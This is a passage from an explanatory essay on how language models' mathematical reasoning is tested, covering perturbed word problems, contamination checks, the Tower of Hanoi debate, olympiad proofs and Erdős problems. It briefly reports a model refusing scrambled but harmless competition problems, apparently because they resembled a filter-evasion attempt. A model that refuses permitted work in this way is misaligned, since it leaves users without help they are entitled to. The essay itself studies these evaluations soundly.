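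The drops from extra clauses are too large for such slips to explain, but longer problems are harder for anyone. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy falls faster than the number of steps grows, as they would expect if the models were matching patterns. Phi-3-mini keeps 79% of its accuracy when they add one clause, but only 59% of that when they add a second. But the clauses are not equally difficult. In the phone problem, the first adds another price, while the second adds a condition and a percentage.

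When irrelevant sentences are added, scores again fall by far more than chance would explain, and the disagreement is over whether the models reasoned badly or misunderstood the question. School problems rarely contain useless information, so a solver may assume that every sentence matters. Sometimes the wording encourages this. One problem asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins if the buyers plan to donate some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful person might hesitate. The kiwi problem is not ambiguous in this way, since small kiwis still count as kiwis. Another problem clearly asks what Liam should pay now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, but o1-preview calculated last year's total.

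A partial control tested whether the models had only misunderstood what kind of question they were being asked. Instead of the usual solved examples, the models received either eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant sentence or eight other problems whose solutions correctly ignored such a sentence. If misunderstanding were the only problem, these examples should have helped. Llama-3-8B did no better with either kind, but some other models improved greatly after seeing solved versions of the same problem, even though they were weaker on GSM8K. The control is therefore evidence against a simple misunderstanding in some models, but not all.

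The study's biggest gap is its lack of human results. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they would not expect such variation from a schoolchild who really understood mathematics, but they did not test any. Many children might also subtract the five kiwis. If so, the models' error would still be a weakness that matters to users, but it would not show that the models lack a kind of reasoning those children have.

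### Changes that break the method

The steps for solving a word problem still work when only its numbers change. A model that had memorised the steps for working out the price of a phone call could apply them to any prices and call lengths and pass the test. To catch that, the tester has to change the problem so that the memorised steps give a wrong answer.

Suppose the original question asks for the smallest value of x² − 6x + 10. This expression equals (x − 3)² + 1, so the answer is 1. If the expression becomes x² − 8x + 20, the same method gives (x − 4)² + 4, and the answer is 4. But if the tester keeps the original expression and adds that x must be at least 5, the method fails because x can no longer be 3. The smallest value is now 5, at x = 5. A model that repeats the memorised steps will still answer 1.

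For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues had human annotators rewrite problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in some cases so that the original method no longer worked. Paul, Karim and colleagues (2026) report in *GSM-Plus-BN* that every model lost accuracy on the rewritten problems, with the largest drops where the annotators had reworded or restructured them.

This kind of drop in accuracy may only mean that the new problems are harder, because a problem that can't be solved by the usual method often needs a harder method. As a control, testers should give the new problems to people who can solve the originals. The model's wrong answers can also show whether it is repeating its old method, as with the sums in base 9.

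The other common changes also have weaknesses. Most of the changes in the table appear in GSM-Plus, an earlier set of GSM8K variants that Paul and colleagues translated into Bangla.

| Change | Do the old steps still work? | Innocent reason for a drop |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Yes | An odd or confusing name |
| New numbers | Yes | Harder arithmetic |
| New wording | Yes | A less clear sentence |
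| Irrelevant sentence | Yes | The solver assumes that it matters |
| Extra operation | Only in part | A longer problem |
| Reversed question | No | A harder problem to solve |
| Missing fact | No, as there is no answer | The solver assumes that there must be one |

### Reformatted, renumbered and reversed problems in 2026

The newest frontier models with published results of this kind are from early 2026. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics, such as by reversing the word order or interleaving two problems letter by letter. Where necessary, the prompt explained how to undo the scrambling. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's drop was mainly due to refusals,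 and the researchers suspect that the scrambled text triggered its safety filters because it resembled an attempt to get round them. Accuracy also fell sharply for open models, including by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B.

The models had to unscramble the text before solving the problems, so the open models' drops in accuracy are weak evidence of poor mathematics. When the researchers wrote the 2024 problems into a grid with every second line running backwards, Gemini solved 99% and Qwen3 16%. When the text ran down one column and up the next, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. The mathematics was identical, so the extra failures must have come from reading the grid or from running out of tokens, since answers over 32,000 tokens counted as wrong. An obvious control would be to ask the models only to restore the text.

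Golikov and colleagues used a different experiment to try to separate unscrambling from solving. They gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone, which suggests that their working on the earlier problems interferes with solving the last one.

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) changed only the numbers in GSM8K problems. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the new version she sells 30 and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36. A language model proposed the changes, a program recomputed the answers, and automatic checks removed more than half of the candidates. Of the 732 problems left, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B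 solved 87.8%, DeepSeek-R1 (70B) 80.6% and Google's Gemma 4 (31B) 74.2%.

The researchers report drops of 12 points for GPT-OSS, 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Gemma 4, but these figures are too high. They used only problems that GPT-OSS had solved in the original version, and they measured every model's drop from 100%. DeepSeek-R1 had solved only 83.0% of the original problems and Gemma 4 only 81.4%, so compared with those scores they lost about 2 and 7 points. Their true drops are probably somewhere in between, since problems that one model can solve tend to be easier for the others too. GPT-OSS would have scored below 100% even with the original numbers, because a model that makes occasional errors will fail some problems it solved the first time. The researchers could have measured the true drops by running all three models again on the original versions of the 732 problems. On two collections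 of simpler word problems, all three models got over 96% of the renumbered versions right.

*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reversed problems by giving the original answer and asking for one of the original numbers. The phone problem would become "A 60-minute call costs $31. After how many minutes did the price drop?" It tested 20 open models, with mixed results. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 52% to 41% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 57% to 43% for Mixtral-8x7B, but stayed at about 97% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and rose from 95% to 96% for Gemma-3-27B.

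Many models did better on reversed versions of the 2025 AIME problems than on the originals, with Gemma-3-27B rising from 16% to 44%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gains partly to low starting scores and the small number of problems. The reversed problems may also be easier to guess, because the missing number is often small, whereas an AIME answer can be any whole number up to 999. But reversal can reveal a weakness that changing the numbers does not, as many models failed reversed GSM8K problems after solving the template versions with new numbers.

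GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up well against reformatting, while smaller open models still scored lower on at least some of the changes. The renumbering and reversal studies included no closed frontier models, so their results don't show how the leading models would do.

### How to detect contamination

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test problems, as OpenAI did with GPT-3's sums. Developers often delete training text that shares long strings of words with a benchmark, and some also compare texts by meaning. A search for shared strings misses translations and paraphrases, and outsiders can't search data that a company keeps secret.

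Researchers who can see a model's probabilities can measure how likely the model rates the test's text, as in the GSM1k study. But that also depends on how the model was tuned, as the two versions of Mixtral show. Researchers can also compare the original wording with a paraphrase. If the paraphrase is just as clear but the model assigns the original a higher probability, it may have been trained on the original. Other methods are to ask the model to complete a test problem from its opening words, or to test it on problems published after it was trained.

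Another method is to change one number in a problem and see whether the model still gives the old answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with GSM8K problems in 11 languages. It used problems that small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 could answer without written working, since those answers might have been recalled. In English, the largest of these models gave the old answer in at least one of ten attempts on 32% of the changed problems when it answered without working, and on 20% when it wrote out its working. These figures are upper limits on memorisation, because about 10% of the changes left the right answer the same and a model with ten attempts may hit the old answer by chance. When the paper reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the same model solved 81% without working and 99% with it.

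Zhao and colleagues checked how often models answered a reversed problem with the original problem's answer. In one case, a model correctly worked out the new answer, −1, rejected it because a number of feet could not be negative, and then produced a false calculation that led to the original answer, 20. This is hard to explain without some memory of the original problem, but such cases were rare. Averaged over all the models, only 1.4% of answers to reversed GSM8K problems matched the original answer. The models got about 23% of these problems wrong, so this was roughly one error in 16. The rate was higher for MATH, at 2.9%, and lower for AIME 2025, at 0.4%, as one would expect if models had more often seen the older problems. A model that had memorised the method instead of the answer would not show up in these figures, because its wrong answers would differ from the original ones.

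## Puzzles of growing size: a claim that models cannot reason

Besides rewriting a word problem, researchers can keep a problem's rules fixed and make it bigger. In June 2025, a group at Apple did this with four puzzles and reported that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, fail completely beyond a certain size. Some readers took this as evidence that such models cannot really reason. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, for example, cited it as showing that even the latest models fail to reason reliably beyond what they were trained on. Critics soon proposed several other explanations for the failures.

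### The Apple experiment

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles because they suspected that competition problems had leaked into training data. Models had done worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people had done better. The puzzles were these:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
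| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, without moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs in a boat for two |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

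The model had to write out every move without using tools. A simulator then played the moves, and a single illegal move made the answer wrong. The researchers collected 25 answers for each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a similar model that doesn't write out long reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

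On small puzzles, models that did not write out long reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were ahead. On large ones, both kinds scored close to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, most models failed with three pairs.

The models wrote more working as the puzzles grew, but wrote less near the point of collapse, even though they had most of their allowance left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a sign of a basic limit on how far extra working can help.

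The researchers also put a solution method in the prompt. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They had expected following a method to be much easier than finding one, so they concluded that the models had trouble carrying out exact steps. For Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave the standard method, which the models probably knew already. For Checker Jumping, it gave only a search procedure, which was to try each possible move and go back after a dead end. A model following that procedure still has to search for the solution, so the Checker Jumping test doesn't show whether it can carry out known steps.

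### Output limits and small errors

To move n disks, the solver moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the fewest moves needed, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is a reply that Lawsen says Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. It estimates that models use about ten tokens per move, so listing the moves for 15 disks would take about 328,000 tokens, five times the allowance. No model could have passed that test, however well it reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from their paper.

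Small error rates also compound over many moves, as they do in long sums. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of L moves without a mistake is p^L. The last three columns of the table give this probability for three values of p.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
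| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

A model that uses the correct method and gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 77% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks but only 2% with twelve. Plotted against the number of disks, this drop would look like a sudden collapse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same relationship to calculate the longest task a model can complete half the time. If p is the accuracy per step, that length is ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make a model capable of much longer tasks. In Tower of Hanoi, though, each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can handle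 only about three more disks at the same success rate.

Some of Apple's results fit this calculation. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine disks. An error rate per move that gives 18.2% success over the 255 moves for eight disks would give about 3% over the 511 moves for nine, or less than one success in 25 attempts on average.

### Where the first mistakes come

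Other results don't fit a constant error rate. Shojaee and colleagues report that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100. This is their main answer to the output-limit objection, because a model has written only about 1,000 tokens of its list by then. A first error around move 100 also implies an error rate of roughly 1% per move. At that rate Claude would have solved about 73% of five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them, so its accuracy per move must have fallen as the puzzles grew.

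Claude sometimes made a mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, although it could get past move 100 with ten. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for ten. A model that ran one fixed procedure would therefore do equally well on the moves the two puzzles share. A few runs could differ this much by chance, but a consistent difference would mean that the model was working differently on the larger puzzle.

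Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* quotes a similar objection from the software engineer Sean Goedecke, who argues that eight disks and ten disks are different tests. A model may work through every move for eight disks but look for a shortcut for ten, which would also explain why it writes out less working. Lawsen cites an answer that broke off with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". He admits that the models collapsed well before they reached any token limit, and suggests that they stop too soon. Stopping early would explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning. *Lost in Context* (2026) has since used Tower of Hanoi to look for signs of "context anxiety" in long tasks.

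Shojaee and colleagues also checked whether the errors came from randomness in how the model picks tokens. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always use the most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. But this doesn't rule out small errors, because the most probable token can be wrong. The evidence is also thin. There is only one standard eight-disk puzzle, and without randomness a model will give nearly the same answer to it every time, so repeated runs add little evidence.

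### Impossible river crossings

When the boat holds only three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs. As Lawsen pointed out, the original Apple paper included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure, so even a model that correctly said the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

The revised paper leaves these puzzles out, saying only that larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the problem. Shojaee and colleagues argue that their finding stands because most of the models failed with three pairs, where the first wrong move could come as early as move four. This is a better argument than the one from Tower of Hanoi. The three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves, so output limits cannot explain a score near zero. Occasional slips cannot explain it either, because a model with 99% accuracy per move would complete all 11 moves about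 90% of the time.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and slightly modified versions of Apple's prompts. Gemini had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat that held two. It did worst with five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work. With a boat that held four, it solved the puzzle for as many as 100 pairs.

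The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 trips without separating any actor from their agent. The result does show that a model can write about 200 correct moves in a row when the pattern is simple. The result for three pairs matters more, because another reasoning model from the same year easily solved a puzzle that most of the models Apple tested could not. The failure was therefore specific to particular models and not a limit of reasoning models in general.

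Lawsen also objects that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. The revised paper prints the prompt without that request.

### Asking for a program

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 almost always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concludes that the models understood the method all along, but admits that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

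The obvious alternative explanation is that the model recalled the program, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and the solution is only a few lines long. A fairer test would change the rules so that the textbook program gives wrong moves.

Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point in defending their ban on tools. They compare giving a model tools to letting a student use software in a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method. That is a good reason not to let a model run code, but it doesn't quite answer Lawsen, whose models wrote a program but didn't have to run it.

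The two experiments measure different things. The models could state a method for Tower of Hanoi, but they couldn't reliably carry it out step by step for hundreds of moves. Goedecke says the puzzles test "computer-like algorithm-following" more than the kind of reasoning that mathematics requires. Someone who counts accurate execution as part of reasoning can still call this a failure of reasoning. In terms of competence and performance, the dispute is partly over which competence the puzzles are supposed to measure. Apple's researchers did not test people on the puzzles, so their results don't show how many moves a person who knew the method could write out without a mistake.

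### Retests without the output limit

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves that led back to earlier positions. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested the explanation differently, giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models up to 30,000 tokens for a full solution. None of their answers reached that limit.

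These tests make it unlikely that output limits caused the failures at around eight disks. They don't rule out small errors as the cause, because one wrong move still spoils the solution, however many stages the tester divides it into.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tried to explain the failures as accumulated errors. They asked models for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks numbered in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. The prompt gave a simple rule for choosing which disk to move, so the models didn't have to find a method. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

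Raju and Netrapalli agree that the simple formula p^L fits such data poorly. They propose that a model's attention is always slightly off, and that these small errors add up over a long, repetitive text until they push the model to a wrong token. The resulting formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the answer can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

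accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

Suppose a model gets all of the first 100 moves right 63% of the time. With a constant error rate, it would score about 79% on 50 moves and 40% on 200. Under this formula, it would instead score 98% on 50 moves and 22% on 200. Accuracy stays high for longer and then falls more steeply, even though the model works the same way throughout.

The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and three models, including Tower of Hanoi. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many S-shaped declines, so a good fit doesn't prove that the theory has identified the cause. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked once the prompt made the model use one method, which suggests Gemini had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. Models might also use different methods for puzzles of different sizes.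 The theory also doesn't explain why models would fail an 11-move river crossing.

*LEAD* (2026) uses a design that could separate the possible causes more directly. The prompt gives the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and the model must write the new position after every move, so the researchers can tell whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the position. They also compare solving the whole puzzle in one long text with making a single move given only the current position. If a model does well on single moves but badly in the long text, it can choose the right moves and has trouble with the length.

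### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine kinds of puzzle. The stronger models could solve larger puzzles, but every model eventually failed as the puzzles grew. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. The ranking varied by puzzle. Gemini and DeepSeek got furthest in Tower of Hanoi, and GPT-5 Pro in Checker Jumping.

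The researchers predicted that a model that reasons would get worse gradually and that one relying on pattern matching would collapse abruptly. They observed abrupt drops and concluded that the models rely on brittle patterns. But their paper also gives the formula p^L, which predicts a steep drop in Tower of Hanoi even for a model that uses the right method throughout. An abrupt drop is therefore consistent with both hypotheses. They also count answers as "collapse" if they were incomplete or the scoring program couldn't read them, which mixes failures of reasoning with failures of format and length.

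*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 other puzzles at four levels of difficulty, with five examples at each level. On many of them its score fell from five out of five to zero at the hardest level. The amount of working didn't always shrink when the score fell, so a drop in working is not a general sign that a model has reached its limit. In Mosaic, the working fell from about 21,900 tokens at the normal level to 8,900 at the hard level, but in Keen it rose from 13,800 to 40,000.

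The two studies' Sudoku results also differ. Utsho and colleagues found that GPT-5 Pro solved only their easiest level. In the other study, which used a form of Sudoku called Solo, GPT-5 solved all the trivial puzzles, none of the five easy ones, all five at normal difficulty and four of the five hard ones. The two sets of puzzles may differ in difficulty, but failing every easy puzzle while solving most of the harder ones looks more like a problem with the test than a limit on reasoning. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have released newer models since these tests, so the results don't show where the limits are now.

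### When a claim of inability holds

In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht gives a general reason to distrust claims of inability. He describes machine learning as predicting some outcome Y from some data X. One working method is enough to show that Y is predictable, but a researcher who says that "Y is not predictable from X" has to rule out every method, including ones nobody has tried. Recht says that sooner or later some high-school student will change the rules slightly and get the prediction to work.

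Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply long numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. Flash did better with this prompt than either it or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary one. Only the prompt had changed for Flash, so its failures with the ordinary prompt didn't show that it couldn't do those multiplications.

But some changes to the rules also change the task being tested. If a model gets the same multiplication right with a better prompt, that refutes the claim that it can't do it. A correct program doesn't refute the claim that a model can't write out 1,023 correct moves, because writing a program is a different task. Recht's objection is decisive against "models cannot reason", which covers every prompt and task, but much weaker against a claim that defines what counts as the same task.

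Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, describes how exaggerating what models cannot do can cause harm. A common way to exaggerate is to cite the failures of old models as if current models shared them. In 2017, two researchers showed that adding a distracting sentence could cut a leading reading-comprehension system's score from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same test, but papers went on citing the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems. Bowman also looked at ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference and found a median gap of nearly three years between a model's release and the paper about its weaknesses.

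A test can also mislead if it consists only of questions a particular model got wrong. That model will score zero even if it rarely makes mistakes, so its score doesn't measure how capable it is.

Bowman accepts that hype is a problem too, but argues that understating what models can do is a poor remedy. A company that sees its system working will stop trusting researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings, for example about racial bias. Understatement also leaves people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems. Apple's researchers tested models that were current at the time, but anyone who cites their results as a limit of today's models is making the mistake of relying on old ones.

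A natural reply to Recht and Bowman is that a negative claim is sound if it names the model, prompt, token budget and task, as in "Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Apple's prompt, 64,000 tokens and no tools, rarely or never writes a correct solution for ten disks." Like GPT-4's 2023 score on ConceptARC, such a claim stays true when better models appear, but it still needs statistical support. If a model fails all 25 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 11% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), so the result supports "rarely" but not "never".

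A tester has to name the conditions and also show that success was possible under them. "These models fail to solve River Crossing for six pairs with a boat for three" was specific and true, but it gave no information about the models, because no solution exists. A tester can show that success was possible by, for instance, having a simple program produce an answer that fits the token budget and that the simulator accepts. Apple's ten-disk puzzle passes this check, since the list of moves takes only about 10,000 tokens.

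With that check, the narrow claim is good evidence for anyone who wants a model to carry out a thousand exact steps by hand. To conclude that "the model cannot reason", a researcher has to rule out other explanations, just as they would before concluding from a high score that "the model can reason". For Tower of Hanoi, those explanations include accumulated errors and a switch to shortcuts on large puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning, but their title doesn't reflect this limit.

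## New competition problems and open research problems

A model cannot recall a solution that nobody had published before its training data cutoff, so testers can rule out plain recall by checking dates. Competitions supply new problems every year, and research mathematics has thousands of open (unsolved) ones. A model that solves such a problem may have worked out the solution alone, but there are four other possible explanations.

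| Other explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The model adapted the solution of a similar problem in its training text | Experts compare its method with those in the literature |
| The model looked up the solution during the test | The tester cuts off web access |
| A person supplied the main idea | The tester fixes the prompt in advance and publishes the whole exchange |
| The developer reported only the successes | The tester lists the problems in advance and reports every attempt |

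A model that can solve 1% of open problems will solve about 40 if its developer tries it on 4,000. If the developer reports only those 40, the solutions are still real, but readers will badly overestimate the model. The mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, in 2025 avoided this by reporting every attempt. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), they tried it on 67 problems, and it slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8.

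### Marking answers and marking proofs

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers, so a program can mark them. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) require proofs, and human experts mark each one out of seven.

A right answer can rest on a false argument. Suppose a solver must find the largest number of regions that a circle can be divided into by the straight lines joining five points on it. One, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions, so the solver may guess that the number keeps doubling and correctly answer 16. But six points give 31 regions, not 32, so the doubling rule is false. A program that checks only the answer gives this solver full marks, while an examiner who wants a proof gives few or none. High scores on answer-only tests are therefore evidence that a model gets right answers, but not that it writes valid proofs.

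In mid-2025, models did far better on answers than on proofs. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, a report that Grok's developer xAI paid for but did not control, says that Grok 4 scored 88% on three answer-only school competitions. It scored 12% on the proofs of the 2025 IMO. Human experts from MathArena, an independent project, marked the proofs using a fixed scheme and without knowing which model wrote each one.

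The gap has other causes besides the format. Epoch AI rates the difficulty of the IMO problems at 7 to 9 out of 10 and that of the answer-only problems at 2 to 6. Grok 4 also often gave an answer without any argument, so MathArena repeated the test with a prompt that drew out longer responses. The score rose only to 21%, and no solution earned more than 3 of the 7 marks. Testers would have to mark the same solutions twice, once for the answer and once for the proof, to isolate the effect of the format.

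MathArena also tested models on the 2025 USAMO soon after the organisers released its problems. Until Grok 4 appeared, the models open to the public had fully solved only the two easiest of the six. xAI then reported a score of 62% for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model in parallel, but xAI's own staff had marked the proofs. Epoch AI's reviewer read two of the solutions and found serious faults in both. One problem asks for a proof that whole cupcakes can be shared among people with different tastes so that everyone is satisfied, but Grok proved this only for cupcakes that can be cut into pieces. In the other, Grok used known facts about Gabriel graphs, a kind of network few contestants would have known. It got further than earlier models, but the reviewer attributed this more to its background knowledge than to any new idea.

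Epoch AI suggests that proofs lagged behind because reinforcement learning works best with answers that a program can check, and a program can't easily check a proof in ordinary language.

### Gold-level and perfect Olympiad scores

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced that unreleased models had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The competition's markers graded Google's proofs, and OpenAI had former medallists grade its own. Vatter notes in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that both models solved the five easier problems, failed the hardest, and tied for 27th place with 46 students.

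These scores came within days of MathArena's low ones, and better models only partly explain the difference. Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, reported the same result with the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro after changing the prompts and adding software to organise the model's work, so MathArena's test probably understated what Gemini could do. Easier problems may also have raised the scores, since expert ratings put the first five among the easier sets of recent years.

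A year later, AFP reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored 100% on the 2026 IMO. Seven of the 666 human contestants did the same.

Olympiad problems are new, but their writers design them so that a well-prepared student can solve them in a few hours by known methods. A model trained on thousands of past solutions therefore has an advantage even on new problems. Known methods may not be enough to solve an open research problem.

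### First Proof

In early 2026, eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof to test whether models could help with real research. They took ten lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a main theorem, from papers they had finished but not yet published. They posted the problems with encrypted proofs and gave everyone a week to work on them before releasing the key. Posting the proofs in encrypted form showed that they already existed without revealing them to the contestants.

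The team had first tried the problems on publicly available chatbots, which solved two of the ten. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026) reports that after the challenge opened, OpenAI said it had solved six, but a mathematician soon found an error in one. The other five seem to have held up. Google also solved six, some of them different from OpenAI's.

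Ten problems give only a rough estimate of a success rate, so the difference between two and six is weaker evidence than it looks. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. The companies also used more than a single model. In a common arrangement, several models criticise a draft proof and send it back for correction, which removes many mistakes.

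Outsiders also did not know how much the companies' own mathematicians had contributed, because the companies did not publish all of their exchanges with the models. The chatbots' two solutions are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone, although the companies' results may better show what their systems could do. The team planned to agree on controls with the companies before the next round.

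Even the dates gave less protection against existing solutions than they seemed to. The team had tried to make sure no solution was available, but Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that a partial proof of one problem soon turned up online. Its author, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, had forgotten it was on his personal website, and the Wayback Machine had archived a copy.

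Judging the answers was also slow. The challenge attracted a large number of submissions from enthusiasts, many of whom could not tell whether their chatbot's proof was sound. Lauren Williams, a member of the team, said that a model offers a solution about 90% of the time and sounds confident about it. If the public chatbots offered nine proofs for the ten problems and two were right, about 22% of their proofs were correct. For a mathematician who has to check the proofs, this rough figure matters as much as the number of problems solved.

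### Erdős problems that someone had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website that marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used it to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

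On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that nobody there knew of a solution, so an open problem might already have been solved. Gowers (2026) recalls in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that people could at first dismiss the models' successes on these problems because many of the answers were already in the literature.

Finding them was still useful. Google's Gemini found that a passing remark in a 1981 paper settled problem 1089, although its author had not realised this. Seeing the connection is evidence of mathematical skill, because the model has to recognise that two differently worded statements are equivalent, but it is a different skill from proving the statement.

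The searches also quickly raised the site's count of solved problems. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems changed from open to solved during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, or five or six a month, some because people had rediscovered old solutions. AI tools then helped to settle about 100 in roughly four months. Most of these solutions came from searching the literature. Others combined known theorems, and at least two were original proofs that a model produced with little human input. The total therefore doesn't show how much new mathematics the tools produced.

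By May 2026, researchers were reporting how many problems they had attempted as well as how many they had solved. *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes proofs and each step is checked in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The system settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (about 3%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences (about 9%).

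### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

In the same month, an internal OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. In 1946, Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

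Unlike in the October episode, it is very unlikely that specialists had overlooked a published solution, because the problem was famous and they had worked on it for 80 years. People who propose a conjecture also expect it to be true, so a model that merely repeated what mathematicians had written about this one would have leaned towards the wrong answer.

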